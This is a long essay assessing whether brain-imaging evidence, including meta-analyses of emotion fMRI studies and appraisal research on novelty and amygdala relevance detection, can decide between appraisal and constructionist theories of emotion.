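# Whether brain imaging can decide between appraisal and constructionist theories of emotion

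## The two theories and what brain imaging measures

Psychologists and neuroscientists disagree about what emotions are and how they arise. Appraisal theorists hold that emotions arise from evaluations of events, such as whether an event is new, whether it affects one's goals, and whether one can do anything about it. Constructionists hold that emotions arise when the brain uses concepts learned from experience to interpret bodily feelings and the current situation. Researchers on both sides support their views with evidence from brain imaging, which records activity in the living brain.

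People have long hoped that the brain could settle the matter. In 1890 William James wrote that emotions must either have their own centres in the brain or arise in the sensory and motor centres that already do other work. In *The brain basis of emotion*, the best-known statistical summary of emotion imaging, Lindquist, Wager and colleagues (2012) considered James's two alternatives and favoured shared centres. Most appraisal theorists today would agree. They differ from constructionists over how the shared parts produce an emotion, and brain imaging bears on that question much less directly.

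### One insult, two descriptions

Suppose Maria is presenting a budget at a staff meeting when a colleague says that she has obviously not checked her numbers. Her face grows hot, her heart speeds up and she answers sharply. That evening she tells a friend how angry she was.

An appraisal theorist starts from the remark and what it means for Maria. The psychologist Magda Arnold introduced the term "appraisal" in 1960 because she thought that perceiving an event was not enough to set off an emotion. According to *Comment* (Brosch, 2013), Arnold held that the perceiver must also register, at once and without reflection, that the event is good or bad for her. Maria registers that the remark is unexpected, that it affects something she cares about (her standing at work), that it harms that standing, that the colleague is responsible, that she can answer back, and that people are not supposed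 to talk like that in meetings. Each of these is a value on an appraisal variable, a dimension along which a person evaluates an event. *Flavors of Appraisal Theories of Emotion* (Moors, 2014) lists goal relevance, goal congruence, expectancy, agency and control as the variables that most appraisal theorists share.

These variables describe how an event relates to a person's concerns, so the same event can produce different emotions in different people. Ortony (2025), in *The Challenge of "Defining" Emotions*, gives the example of the 2022 World Cup final, where the same penalty shootout left the Argentine players joyful and the French players disappointed.

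The psychologist Klaus Scherer has worked out the sequence in most detail, in what he calls the component process model. On this model a person runs through four groups of checks in a fixed order, which *Evidence of emotion-antecedent appraisal checks in electroencephalography and facial electromyography* sets out:

- relevance, which includes novelty, intrinsic pleasantness and bearing on one's goals;
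- implications, such as who caused the event, how likely its consequences are and whether they help or hinder;
- coping potential, meaning how well one can deal with those consequences;
- normative significance, the fit with one's self-image, norms and values.

The results of these checks drive changes in the body, action tendency (such as readiness to attack or withdraw), expression and feeling. Scherer (2009) emphasises how these response systems become synchronised. The changes can begin before the last check. The novelty of the remark may briefly slow Maria's heart before she has worked out what the colleague meant. The process also repeats. Scherer (2022), in *Theory convergence in emotion science is timely and realistic*, describes someone who suffers a loss, inclines to aggression, and then remembers that the blunder was his own, which changes both his evaluation and his action tendency.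 If Maria recalls that she did skip the final check of her figures, her anger may change too.

A constructionist describes the same minute differently. Maria always has core affect, which is her brain's representation of the state of her body. People sometimes feel core affect as pleasure or displeasure with some degree of arousal. The remark makes Maria's core affect unpleasant and high in arousal, but that is not yet anger, because people can take a racing heart for a physical symptom, for being wound up, for fear or for anger. Her state becomes anger through conceptualization, in which her brain uses stored knowledge of earlier slights, and of what the people around her call anger, to give the sensations a meaning and a cause.

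Lindquist and colleagues add two operations to core affect and conceptualization. Emotion words group instances that may have little in common into one category, and executive attention helps select which stored knowledge a person uses. None of the four operations is specific to emotion. The brain regions that support conceptualization, for instance, are also active when people recall the past or imagine the future.

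According to Lindquist and colleagues, knowledge that the situation brings to mind can shift core affect, and most often the two constrain each other, so the bodily change need not come before the label. More recent constructionist work puts prediction at the start. In *Emotions Are Folk Concepts in a Predicting Brain*, Lindquist (2026) argues that the brain continually predicts what is coming and adjusts the body in advance, and that a concept such as "anger" is a cluster of such predictions about causes, behaviour and physiology. In many Western cultures the cluster concerns blocked goals, broken norms and asserting oneself, while in Japan it concerns a breach of harmony and the wish to mend it. On this account, Maria might have experienced a rather different anger if she had grown up in Osaka.

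The two descriptions overlap a good deal, and according to Brosch they differ mainly in how they explain the bodily change. For an appraisal theorist, Maria's heart speeds up because she has already evaluated the remark as important, so the change carries information about the event. For a constructionist, Brosch writes, the change has no specific cause and gets its meaning when Maria categorizes it in light of the situation. This contrast fits older constructionist models better than predictive ones, in which a guess that already carries meaning helps cause the bodily change.

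### Appraisals as causes and appraisals as contents

Not all appraisal theorists make the causal claim, and without it there is nothing for imaging to test. Barrett (2017), in *Categories and Their Role in the Science of Emotion*, uses novelty to explain the distinction. On a causal appraisal theory, some process in Maria's mind or brain evaluates how new the remark is, and its output helps to produce the emotion. On a constitutive theory, "novelty" only describes her experience of the remark as coming out of nowhere, and implies nothing about a mechanism.

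Gerald Clore and Andrew Ortony are the usual examples of theorists who keep the appraisal variables but drop the claim that appraisal causes emotion. Moors finds their position puzzling because, if the same variable describes both the situation and the feeling, some mental process presumably leads from one to the other, and that process looks very much like appraisal.

In a reply to Scherer, Lindquist and colleagues wrote that if appraisals are the contents of an emotional experience, his predictions and theirs hardly differ, but if appraisals are causes, researchers have to find out whether his list of processes or theirs explains emotions better. By 2026 Lindquist was presenting constitutive appraisal models as partners of constructionism. Brain data could therefore decide between constructionism and an appraisal theory only if that theory treats appraisals as causes.

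Causal theories also come in two kinds. In discrete appraisal theories, such as those of Richard Lazarus and Ira Roseman, a pattern of appraisals determines which emotion occurs, and the emotion then triggers the rest of the response, possibly through its own brain circuit. In dimensional theories, such as Scherer's, each appraisal value shapes part of the response and the emotion is whatever emerges, so there are as many emotions as combinations of values. Moors points out that dimensional theorists, like constructionists, think emotions emerge from processes that are not specific to emotion.

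Barrett accepts the distinction but still groups dimensional theories with the theories she opposes. She objects that they explain each feature of experience by a dedicated mechanism of the same name, such as novelty by a novelty detector. Brosch replies, in effect, that appraisals don't need dedicated mechanisms. An appraisal may use brain regions that also do general cognitive work, and it becomes emotional when the information it processes matters to the person. If Brosch is right, a causal appraisal theorist need not expect to find a brain region that does only appraisal, which makes the theory more plausible but also harder to test.

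### Differences among constructionists

James Russell, Lisa Feldman Barrett, and Clore and Ortony are all classed as constructionists, but their theories differ. Russell introduced core affect into the modern debate. He gives attribution, the linking of a feeling to its supposed cause, the role that Barrett gives to categorization. He also allows the components of an emotion to causally influence one another, though more loosely than appraisal theorists usually suppose.

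Barrett first called her theory the conceptual act model and now calls it the theory of constructed emotion. She holds that an emotion category is a population of varied instances with no common core. She also borrows the idea of degeneracy from biology, which means that different structures can produce the same outcome. Maria's anger on two occasions may therefore depend on two different brain states.

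Clore and Ortony were appraisal theorists before they came to constructionism, and arguably they remain so. Ortony still presents the model they devised with Allan Collins as an appraisal theory. He also argues that bodily changes are typical of emotions but not necessary to them, which fits poorly with Lindquist and colleagues' statement that every constructionist model includes some form of sensory input from the body.

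Most of constructionism's claims about the brain come from Barrett's version. She and her co-authors assign core affect to regions including the amygdala, the insula and parts of the orbitofrontal and cingulate cortex. They assign conceptualization largely to the default network, a group of regions that is active when people remember, imagine or think about other minds. Imaging evidence for constructionism is mostly evidence about these proposals, and Russell's version could be largely unaffected if they were wrong.

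### The locationist hypothesis

Early imaging studies of emotion mostly started from basic emotion theory, not from appraisal or constructionist theories. According to basic emotion theory, a few emotions are inborn and each has its own trigger and response, so researchers looked for where in the brain each one was located. Under the locationist hypothesis, each emotion category corresponds consistently and specifically to its own brain region or anatomical network. The most popular form of the hypothesis pairs fear with the amygdala, disgust with the insula, anger with the orbitofrontal cortex and sadness with the anterior cingulate cortex.

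Lindquist and colleagues tested the single-region form because researchers had tested it most often. They explicitly set appraisal models aside, saying that little work from that perspective had looked at the brain, so their 2012 meta-analysis compares constructionism with locationism. Even if locationism were completely refuted, most appraisal theories and some basic emotion theories could still be true. A basic emotion theorist may tie each emotion to an inherited programme that shows up as a pattern in the autonomic nervous system but has no brain region of its own.

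### What the instruments record

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects changes in blood oxygen rather than the firing of neurons itself. These changes follow neural activity because active tissue draws in fresh blood. The response is slow and peaks about five seconds after the event. The scanner divides the brain into cubes called voxels, usually two or three millimetres on a side, each containing hundreds of thousands of neurons. If Maria had sat through her meeting in a scanner, her evaluation of the remark, the jump in her pulse and her recognition of anger might all have occurred within a second or two, and their signals would have overlapped in the recording.

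Researchers usually report a contrast from such a scan, which is the signal in one condition minus the signal in another, for example angry faces minus neutral faces. "Activation" therefore means more activity than in the comparison condition, so the choice of comparison matters. Lindquist and colleagues note that people lying at rest in a scanner are remembering things and thinking about themselves. If rest is the comparison, a region that supports conceptualization could be active in both conditions, and the subtraction could cancel out its signal.

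A coordinate-based meta-analysis pools many contrasts. Papers normally report the coordinates where a contrast was strongest, and the meta-analyst counts how many contrasts have such a peak near a given spot, within 10 millimetres in Lindquist and colleagues' case. Suppose 30 of 60 fear contrasts have a peak near one point in the amygdala, compared with 12 of 60 anger contrasts. A statistical test can then show whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. Pooling removes many false positives and combines data on emotions that few single experiments include together. But it also loses information, because the count reflects only how often a region passed a threshold, not how strongly it responded or the finer pattern of activity within it.

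Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages at the scalp, which large groups of neurons produce when they are active together. It tracks changes from one millisecond to the next, so researchers can use it to study the order in which evaluations happen. Brosch cites markers of novelty and pleasantness at around 100 milliseconds and of goal congruence at 400 to 450. But the skull blurs the signal, so researchers can often locate its source only to within centimetres. Deep structures such as the amygdala also contribute very little to it.

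Electrodes inside the brain record activity to within milliseconds and millimetres. Surgeons implant them for medical reasons, most often to find the source of epileptic seizures, so the recordings come from small numbers of patients and only from the areas the doctors needed to examine.

### Consistency, specificity and functional selectivity

Three terms describe how closely a brain region's activity is associated with an emotion. A region is consistent for fear if it is active whenever fear occurs. It is specific to fear if it is active for fear and for no other emotion. It is functionally selective for fear if it is active more often for fear than for other emotions, though not only for fear.

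The invented counts above show that a region can meet one of these criteria without meeting another. The region is functionally selective for fear, because it shows activation in 30 of 60 fear contrasts but only 12 of 60 anger contrasts. It is not specific to fear, because it shows activation in some anger contrasts too. Read literally, consistency also fails, since half the fear contrasts show no activation there. In practice, meta-analysts ask whether peaks appear in the region more often than a background rate would predict.

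Locationist theories require a brain region to respond both consistently and specifically to one emotion. Constructionist theories are compatible with selectivity, because a general operation may contribute to some emotions more often than to others. Lindquist and colleagues suggest that the amygdala is selective for perceptions of fear because it helps to detect salient sensations. An appraisal theorist could accept almost all of this explanation by replacing "salient" with "relevant".

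### When a finding discriminates between theories

A finding helps decide between two theories only if it is more probable under one than under the other. Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the finding if the first theory is true divided by its probability if the second is true. A person's odds on the first theory over the second after learning of the finding should equal their earlier odds multiplied by this ratio.

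Suppose the probability of finding one region active in both fear and anger is 0.8 under constructionism, 0.8 under a dimensional appraisal theory and 0.1 under locationism. Someone who thought constructionism and locationism equally likely should, after this finding, favour constructionism by eight to one. The finding does not change the odds between constructionism and the appraisal theory, because it is equally probable under both, even though constructionists correctly predicted it.

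The numbers are useful only to the extent that theorists commit to specific predictions. Lindquist and colleagues acknowledged that they were comparing a hypothesis with very specific requirements to one with more flexible requirements. The probabilities a theory assigns to all possible results must add up to one, so a theory that accommodates almost any pattern of activity cannot make the observed pattern very probable. Appraisal theories are also flexible. As Moors concedes, researchers can only infer appraisal from other responses, and most appraisal theorists do not regard it as a necessary cause of the rest of the emotion, so an emotional response without any sign of a prior appraisal would not refute their theories.

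## The constructionist case from meta-analyses

Constructionists argue, roughly, that if fear and anger were separate biological kinds, each with its own machinery, the machinery for fear should be active when people are afraid and quiet when they are angry. If the brain instead assembles both emotions from general operations, the same regions should be active during many emotions, and should also help people remember, use words or direct their attention. Single experiments can't show much either way, because most study one or two emotions in a dozen or so people. Constructionists have therefore relied mainly on meta-analyses, above all the 2012 paper by Lindquist and colleagues.

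### What the 2012 meta-analysis counted

The analysis covers 240 contrasts from 91 studies published from 1993 through 2007. The figure of 234 studies sometimes cited is the size of the group's full database, which also includes studies of general pleasant and unpleasant feelings. The 91 studies used fMRI or positron emission tomography, an older technique that follows blood flow with a radioactive tracer. They covered anger, disgust, fear, happiness or sadness in healthy adults.

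Lindquist and colleagues kept only contrasts between an emotion and a neutral or baseline condition, and dropped direct comparisons between emotions, such as fear minus sadness. They also analysed experience and perception separately. In experience studies, participants felt an emotion in response to pictures, smells, memories or imagined scenes. In perception studies, they looked at or listened to other people's emotional faces, bodies or voices. Combining the two kinds of study could have made each emotion look more varied and hidden a consistent location, so separating them gave locationism a better chance.

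They counted contrasts rather than peaks. Counting peaks would have given one sadness contrast in the database, with 15 peaks, more than twice the influence of another with 6. They did give more weight to larger samples and to studies whose statistics allow conclusions about people in general, not only those scanned.

### Density, chi-square and regression

In the density analysis, the researchers compared, at each voxel in the brain, the share of, say, fear-perception contrasts that had a peak nearby with the average share for perception of the other four emotions. They adjusted for how many peaks each emotion usually has across the whole brain. They then used a chi-square analysis to compare the unadjusted shares at the voxels that had stood out.

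These two tests can disagree. Suppose 40 percent of fear contrasts and 38 percent of the others have a peak near some voxel, but fear contrasts have only half as many peaks in the rest of the brain. Peaks near the voxel then make up a larger share of all peaks for fear than for the other emotions, so the density analysis can detect the voxel as specific to fear. But a fear contrast is hardly more likely than any other to have a peak there, so the chi-square test finds no significant difference. Lindquist and colleagues called a region functionally selective for an emotion if it passed both tests.

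In the logistic regressions, the researchers worked in the opposite direction, starting from a region and testing which features of a contrast predicted a peak there. The features included the emotion, its pleasantness and arousal, the kind of stimulus, and the task, such as whether participants were judging their own feelings. This is useful because an apparent effect of fear may be an effect of the pictures that researchers use to frighten people. But the regressions were exploratory, and many of the features occur together (studies that ask people to recall something mostly ask about personal events). The procedure keeps the best predictor and drops those that closely track it, so it may sometimes attribute a peak to the wrong feature.

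### The amygdala

The best-known locationist claim linked fear to the amygdala. When rats hear a tone that experimenters have paired with electric shocks, they freeze, and the amygdala supports the changes in heart rate and blood pressure that go with freezing. Constructionists think the amygdala has the broader function of detecting what is salient, so they expect it to respond most when the rest of the brain can't easily predict what something means. This is often the case with frightening things, but also with unfamiliar faces and strange pictures. Lindquist and colleagues support this view by pointing out that amygdala responses fade quickly with repetition. They also cite experiments in which amygdala activity went down when people prepared to give a speech in front of an audience, a threat with nothing striking to look at.

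Their own results support the locationists less than they first appear to. In the density analysis, voxels in both amygdalae were more consistently active when participants perceived fear than when they perceived any other emotion. But the chi-square test showed no difference in the raw proportions, so these voxels were not selective for fear. When participants felt fear themselves, neither amygdala was active across studies more often than chance would predict.

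Only the experience of disgust passed both tests, so the amygdala was functionally selective for it, which no locationist had proposed. But the amygdala was not specific to disgust, since other emotions activated the same voxels.

The regressions gave similar results. Perceiving fear roughly doubled the odds of a peak in the left amygdala, and experiencing disgust roughly tripled them. High arousal predicted peaks in the right amygdala, whether the emotion was anger, disgust or fear. Left amygdala activity was less likely when participants recalled or imagined something, which fits the idea that the amygdala responds mainly to the outside world.

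The stimuli may explain why it was fear in one case and disgust in the other. In 53 of the 57 fear-perception contrasts, participants saw startled faces, which students rarely encounter in daily life. In 15 of the 43 disgust-experience contrasts, they saw pictures of things like maggots or mutilated bodies, which are arousing and rare in industrialized countries. The explanation is plausible for fear but weaker for disgust, because nearly two thirds of the disgust contrasts did not use such pictures. Confirming it would take an experiment that varies novelty and emotion separately. The explanation also relies on novelty, which appraisal theorists count among their own variables.

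### The insula and the other proposed locations

Locationists link disgust to the anterior insula because they think disgust evolved from the rejection of bad food, and the insula represents sensations from the gut. Perceived disgust stood out in the right anterior insula in the density analysis, but only four of the voxels were also selective for it. Activity there was more likely when participants were judging their own feelings. Experiencing anger was the best predictor of activity in the left anterior insula.

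Lindquist and colleagues take this to suggest that the insula helps bring bodily feelings into awareness. It is also active when people have a full stomach, move their bodies or have an orgasm. Seeing disgust in others may involve the insula more than seeing other emotions does, because a wrinkled nose and curled lip lead the viewer to simulate nausea.

The evidence for pairing anger with the orbitofrontal cortex was little better. The density analysis linked that region to disgust, not anger. The regressions gave the locationist view some support, since experiencing anger about quadrupled the odds of a peak in the left lateral part of the region. But anger also predicted activity in several other left frontal and temporal regions. Lindquist and her colleagues suspect that these regions have to do with the motivation to approach something, which anger often involves. The anterior cingulate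 cortex was not more consistently active for sadness than for other emotions, and one part of it was more consistently active for perceived fear. Happiness could not be tested in the same way because no clear locationist hypothesis about it had emerged, as Lindquist had noted in a 2010 doctoral dissertation that contains an earlier version of the meta-analysis.

### How much the overlap counts against locationism

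Lindquist and colleagues treat as their main finding that every brain region active for one emotion category was also active for at least one other. Taken literally, this rules out regions specific to one emotion, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds because the standard is so strict. A single anger contrast with a stray peak within a centimetre of a fear region is enough to disqualify that region, and some of the contrasts come from only six or seven participants. A meta-analysis of this kind would probably find some overlap even if a true fear region existed.

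The missing preferences are stronger evidence against dedicated emotion regions. Noise can add a few stray peaks from other emotions to a fear region, but it should not hide a large difference in how often fear and other emotions activate it. If sadness were located in the anterior cingulate cortex, sadness contrasts should have shown activation there more often than contrasts for other emotions, and they did not.

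A locationist can reply that each emotion has its own network rather than its own region. Lindquist and colleagues acknowledge that their 2012 analyses did not test this, but they offer a separate argument against it. Scans of people at rest show which regions rise and fall in activity together, and these groupings partly reflect anatomical connections. If evolution had supplied a network for each emotion, they argue, surveys of resting activity should have found a fear network or an anger network. Those surveys had instead found the default network and networks for attention and personal salience, which look more like the general operations that constructionists propose. To argue this, they have to assume that an inherited emotion network would be detectable in people who are lying still and feeling nothing in particular.

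Celeghin, Diano and colleagues (2017), in *Basic Emotions in Human Neuroscience*, object to the standard itself, arguing that one brain structure can serve many functions depending on which other structures are active with it. They call this property pluripotentiality. If they are right, the amygdala could contribute to fear as part of one network and to disgust as part of another, and this overlap would not be evidence against basic emotions. Their argument defends basic emotion theory against the 2012 findings, but it also brings the theory closer to constructionism, which likewise holds that a region's role depends on what else is active. The two theories still disagree about whether evolution produced these combinations of regions.

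### From co-activation to mental operations

The constructionist case also has a positive part, which is that the shared regions match the operations constructionists had proposed. This part relies heavily on an earlier meta-analysis from the same group, by Hedy Kober and colleagues (2008). They looked at which regions tend to appear in the same studies, rather than which regions go with which emotion, and they included studies that did not distinguish between emotions at all. If studies that report activity in region A usually also report it in region B, their method places the two close together on a statistical map, and a clustering procedure then divides the map into groups.

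Kober and colleagues found six groups, which Lindquist and colleagues relate to their operations as follows:

- the core limbic and lateral paralimbic groups belong to the network for core affect;
- parts of the medial posterior and medial prefrontal groups belong to the network for conceptualization;
- the cognitive and motor control group fits the networks for both language and executive attention;
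- the occipital or visual group has no counterpart among the original four operations.

The match is suggestive but loose. One group has to cover two operations, and the authors proposed that the theory might need an extra ingredient, for processing sights and sounds, to account for the visual group. More importantly, the clustering shows only that regions appear together. The labels come from other research, in which the same regions were active while people remembered, spoke or paid attention, and most of these regions do several things. The groups also fit other theories. In a commentary, the psychologist Ross Buck pointed out that they resemble the limbic system that Papez and MacLean described decades earlier.

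The 2012 analysis also found that regions for conceptualization, language and executive attention were consistently active across the five emotions. This activity might reflect the tasks, since participants in emotion studies often recall events or label faces. Lindquist and colleagues answer that every contrast subtracted a neutral condition, so these regions were more active during emotion, and they conclude that the activity is integral to emotion. That conclusion does not quite follow, because people may remember a funeral in more detail than a trip to the supermarket, and the extra activity would then reflect better remembering and play no part in producing the sadness.

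### Pairwise comparisons

Two years before the 2012 paper, Vytal and Hamann had published a meta-analysis that seemed to show the opposite. They used a related method, called activation likelihood estimation, and compared the five emotions two at a time. All ten pairs differed somewhere in the brain. According to Celeghin and colleagues, the regions they linked to each emotion included:

- the amygdala and insula for fear;
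- the orbitofrontal cortex for anger;
- the anterior insula, ventral prefrontal cortex and amygdala for disgust;
- the front part of the anterior cingulate for happiness;
- the medial prefrontal cortex and a part of the anterior cingulate further back for sadness.

Celeghin and colleagues add that a later meta-analysis, which drew on the BrainMap database of published results, reproduced the findings.

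Hamann argued in his commentary that the two groups reached different conclusions partly because they made different comparisons. Lindquist and colleagues compared each emotion with the average of the other four, which can hide differences between individual emotions. Suppose a region is active in 40 percent of fear contrasts, 60 percent of anger contrasts, 20 percent of sadness contrasts, and 40 percent of contrasts for disgust and for happiness. Fear's 40 percent equals the average for the other four emotions, so activity in the region does not appear to distinguish fear from the others. Compared directly, however, fear differs from both anger and sadness.

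Hamann also objected that the criteria were strict for locationism and lenient for constructionism, an imbalance Lindquist and colleagues had acknowledged. He suggested that if the meta-analysis had found a region for fear, the constructionist model could probably have accommodated it. Lindquist and colleagues replied that their theory is deliberately flexible because it is meant to explain why emotional responses vary so much. They denied that any set of hypotheses would fit the theory, since they had predicted in advance that the same regions would be active across a range of emotions.

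They also reused Vytal and Hamann's results. They took the peaks for anger, disgust, fear and sadness and used resting scans to find the network of regions whose activity rises and falls with each set of peaks. The four networks overlapped in places, and some areas were common to all four. Another criticism was that the method did not correct for studies that reported two peaks very close together, so a single study can count twice.

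Neither reply removes the pairwise differences, but those differences do not establish locationism, because two emotions can differ reliably while using all the same regions to different degrees. Vytal and Hamann's finding that emotion categories have distinguishable activation patterns across the imaging literature is therefore compatible with Lindquist and colleagues' finding that those patterns share regions. Celeghin and colleagues come close to this view when they write that the two meta-analyses had similar results and opposite interpretations.

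### Distributed patterns

Even if no single region identifies an emotion, a combination of regions might. In *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses* (2015), Wager, who also co-wrote the 2012 paper, and his colleagues asked whether patterns of activity could identify an emotion category across different studies. They also asked whether those patterns sat in particular structures or spread across many systems. As constructionists, they expected the patterns to be spread across many systems.

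Their model describes how many peaks a study of each emotion is likely to report and where. Such a model can identify an emotion even if no region is specific to it. As a simplified example with two independent regions, suppose region A has a peak in 60 percent of fear studies and 40 percent of anger studies, while region B has one in 30 percent of fear studies and 50 percent of anger studies. A new study reports a peak in A and none in B. The probability of that result is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 for a fear study and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 for an anger study, so the result favours fear by about two to one. With many more regions, the odds can become much more lopsided.

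Wager and colleagues found that each of the five emotions had a characteristic pattern spread over multiple brain regions. They read this as evidence against basic emotion theories, because the patterns partly overlap and involve regions with other functions. Celeghin and colleagues think the patterns are at least as compatible with basic emotions, which in their view depend on networks.

Constructionists can fairly say that they committed themselves beforehand, since Lindquist and colleagues wrote in 2012 that widely distributed patterns, but not inheritable anatomical networks, would be consistent with their theory. A characteristic pattern also doesn't require a common core, because an average over many studies can help identify fear even if no single episode of fear looks like the average. Still, it is hard to see what result, short of a compact circuit for each emotion, would have counted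 against their theory. If the model had found no patterns, they could have said that instances of an emotion vary too much to have one.

### Eight predictions in one experiment

Meta-analyses pool data from different people in different experiments, so they can't show whether one person's brain does the same thing on two occasions when that person is angry. Gündem, Potočnik and colleagues, including Barrett, designed an fMRI experiment to test this in *The neurobiological basis of affect is consistent with psychological construction theory* (2022).

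At least two weeks before the scan, 37 participants each chose two angry, two happy, two sad and two neutral events from their own lives and gave each event a cue word. In the scanner they saw a word, closed their eyes and relived the event for about a minute, then rated how intense the emotion had been. They then did a demanding visual task to clear away the feeling before the next memory. The researchers tested eight predictions, six from basic emotion theory and two from constructionism. Some concerned which regions were active, and others concerned the pattern of activity across voxels within regions that an earlier meta-analysis had linked to emotion.

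| Prediction | Theory | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Each emotion activates its own regions more than other emotions do | Basic emotion | No; the one difference was more anterior cingulate activity for happiness than for anger |
| Two events of the same emotion activate the same regions | Basic emotion | Only for happiness, mostly outside regions linked to emotion |
| Two events of the same emotion have more similar patterns than events of different emotions, relative to neutral memories | Basic emotion | No |
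| Different people activate the same regions for the same emotion | Basic emotion | Barely; at most 19 percent of participants shared a location |
| Different people's patterns are more similar for the same emotion than for different ones | Basic emotion | For happiness and for all emotions pooled; partly for anger; not for sadness |
| Different emotions activate largely the same regions | Construction | Yes |
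| People with a strong response in a region for one emotion also have one for the others | Construction | Yes |
| Two events of the same emotion have more similar patterns than events of different emotions, relative to baseline | Basic emotion | Only for anger |

The results favour constructionism overall, with some exceptions for happiness and anger. The pooled result in the fifth row counts against constructionism, because it means that people's patterns shared something that depended on the emotion. Several of the negative results are also only failures to find a difference, in a modest sample with two events per emotion. One comparison in the third row narrowly missed significance.

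The two constructionist successes are weaker evidence than they look. Gündem and colleagues tested most of the basic emotion predictions against neutral memories, but they tested the constructionist ones against the scanner's baseline. That comparison leaves in activity from everything the conditions share, such as closing one's eyes and recalling a memory, and they concede that this may partly explain the wide overlap. They chose the baseline because, they argue, neutral events also involve conceptualization, language and attention, so subtracting them would remove the processes of interest. Yet in 2012 Lindquist and colleagues had cited activity that remained after such a subtraction as evidence that those processes are integral to emotion. The two positions are compatible if emotions simply use the processes more than neutral events do, but if both are accepted, few results would count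 against the theory. The correlation in the seventh row could partly reflect differences between people in how strongly their blood vessels respond to neural activity, regardless of emotion.

As in 2012, the rival to constructionism was a theory that each emotion has its own neural basis, but Gündem and colleagues called it basic emotion theory and allowed for circuits as well as single regions. *Symptomatic Emotional Responses and Changes in Networks Elicited by Direct Electrical Stimulation*, from 2025, still presents locationism and constructionism as the two predominant schools.

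An appraisal theorist like Scherer would not have made most of the six failed predictions. If Maria had taken part, she might have chosen her colleague's insult as one angry event and a cancelled flight as the other. The insult came from an identifiable person who broke a norm and whom she could answer. The cancellation may have had none of those features. Under a dimensional appraisal theory, these differences should produce different responses, so the theory can also explain why two angry memories would have little in common.

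## The appraisal case from studies of novelty, relevance and other evaluations

A year after Lindquist and colleagues left appraisal theories out of their meta-analysis, Brosch and his Geneva colleague David Sander replied that much of the evidence already existed in studies on other topics. Neuroscientists had long scanned people while they noticed unfamiliar objects, made mistakes or worked out who had caused something, and most appraisal theorists include these evaluations in their theories. Brosch and Sander used such studies to sketch what they call the appraising brain.

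They look for the processing of five appraisal variables, not for individual emotions.

| Variable | What the person evaluates | Main regions proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Is this new or unexpected? | Hippocampus and amygdala, with parts of the prefrontal and temporo-parietal cortex |
| Concern relevance | Does it matter to my needs, goals or values? | Amygdala |
| Goal congruence | Does it help or hinder what I want? | Anterior cingulate and dorsolateral prefrontal cortex; caudate nucleus for success |
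| Agency | Who or what caused it? | Temporo-parietal junction, precuneus and medial prefrontal cortex for other people; insula and motor regions for oneself |
| Norms and values | Does it fit social rules and my own standards? | Anterior temporal lobe for norms; medial prefrontal cortex and striatum for values |

In one appraisal model, a fast, coarse first pass detects that something is new and that it matters. The amygdala then boosts sensory processing and recruits cortical areas for slower evaluations. The results feed back to the amygdala and change its response. After several cycles the evaluation may settle, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex may represent what the situation as a whole means to the person.

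### Novelty

Something can be new to a person because they have never seen it, because they know it but do not expect it in this context, or because they have never met anything like it. Brosch and Sander link novelty from an unexpected context mainly to the hippocampus, which can compare what is happening with stored associations, and novelty from a wholly uncommon item to the amygdala.

*A systems approach to appraisal mechanisms in emotion* (Sander, Grandjean and Scherer, 2005) cites an experiment in which Schwartz and colleagues (2003) showed adults new and familiar neutral faces. The amygdala responded more to the new faces, and the difference was larger in adults whom researchers had classed as inhibited in their second year of life. This fits appraisal theory well, because the same unfamiliar face apparently mattered more to some people than to others. Most research on novelty comes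 from the study of memory and attention, and has no such connection with temperament or feeling.

Wong, Sesso and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Blueprint of Novelty*, pooled 66 fMRI experiments from 62 papers, with 1,771 participants. They classed 27 of the experiments as active, meaning that participants had to memorise new items or judge them, for instance by saying whether they had seen a picture before. In the other 39, classed as passive, the novelty was incidental, as when a rare tone interrupts a run of identical tones and nobody has to respond. Wong and colleagues used activation likelihood estimation, as Vytal and Hamann had done for emotions, to find where the reported peaks converged.

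Both groups of experiments converged on the parahippocampal gyrus (the cortex next to the hippocampus), the right amygdala, the right inferior frontal gyrus and the medial frontal wall, including part of the cingulate cortex. The authors also count the hippocampus as central to the shared network, although the two shared hippocampal clusters measured only 16 and 8 cubic millimetres, compared with 1,136 for the amygdala. Convergence was stronger in the left motor cortex, left inferior frontal gyrus and anterior cingulate for active experiments, and in the left superior temporal gyrus, which processes sound, and the right inferior frontal gyrus for passive ones.

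Two processes can use the same region, so the shared regions do not show that there is a single novelty process. Some of the differences probably have little to do with novelty, which makes them poor evidence for two variants of that process. People in active experiments press buttons, which involves the motor cortex, and many passive experiments use tones. Wong and colleagues favour a continuum over two separate systems and reject the idea of a module specific to novelty. They think the shared regions mostly signal a mismatch between expected and actual input.

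They also concede that they cannot separate novelty from surprise. After the first few times, a rare tone is no longer new, but it is still unexpected. Recordings from monkeys suggest that novelty and surprise involve partly different cells. Neurons in the perirhinal cortex, near the hippocampus, respond mainly to unfamiliar objects, while neurons in the hippocampus and striatum are more sensitive to breaks in an expected sequence. The evidence therefore suggests several related processes that share much of their anatomy.

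This does little to weaken Scherer's theory, which never treated novelty as one thing. In 2005, Sander and colleagues divided the novelty check into suddenness, familiarity and predictability. Later evidence has given less support to the brain regions they proposed. They considered the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the temporo-parietal junction the best supported, and the hippocampus more tentative. Two decades later, the convergence across studies is strongest around the hippocampus, and Wong and colleagues found none at the temporo-parietal junction, possibly because of how they selected studies. They also searched a large database of imaging studies for psychological terms associated with the shared regions, and the terms they found concerned the encoding, retrieval and recognition of memories.

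### Relevance and the fear module

Appraisal theorists made a bold proposal of their own about concern relevance. In the review *The Human Amygdala* (2003), Sander, Jordan Grafman and Tiziana Zalla proposed that the amygdala detects relevance, of which danger is only one kind. An event is relevant in their sense, as Zalla and Sperduti (2013) restate it, if it significantly affects a person's goals, needs or well-being, for better or worse. Around 2000, many neuroscientists thought that the amygdala contained a fear module, a device that reacts automatically and only to threats, and cannot be influenced by what the person thinks or wants. The review argued that the amygdala does not meet these conditions.

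According to Sander and colleagues, if the amygdala were a fear module, only threatening stimuli would activate it more than neutral ones do. A single stray result would violate this strict standard, but the contrary results they list are too many and too varied to be stray. The exceptions include sad and angry faces, pleasant tastes, amusing films, laughter and money. The amygdala also responds to things with no obvious emotional value, such as a stranger's direct gaze or one's own name heard during sleep.

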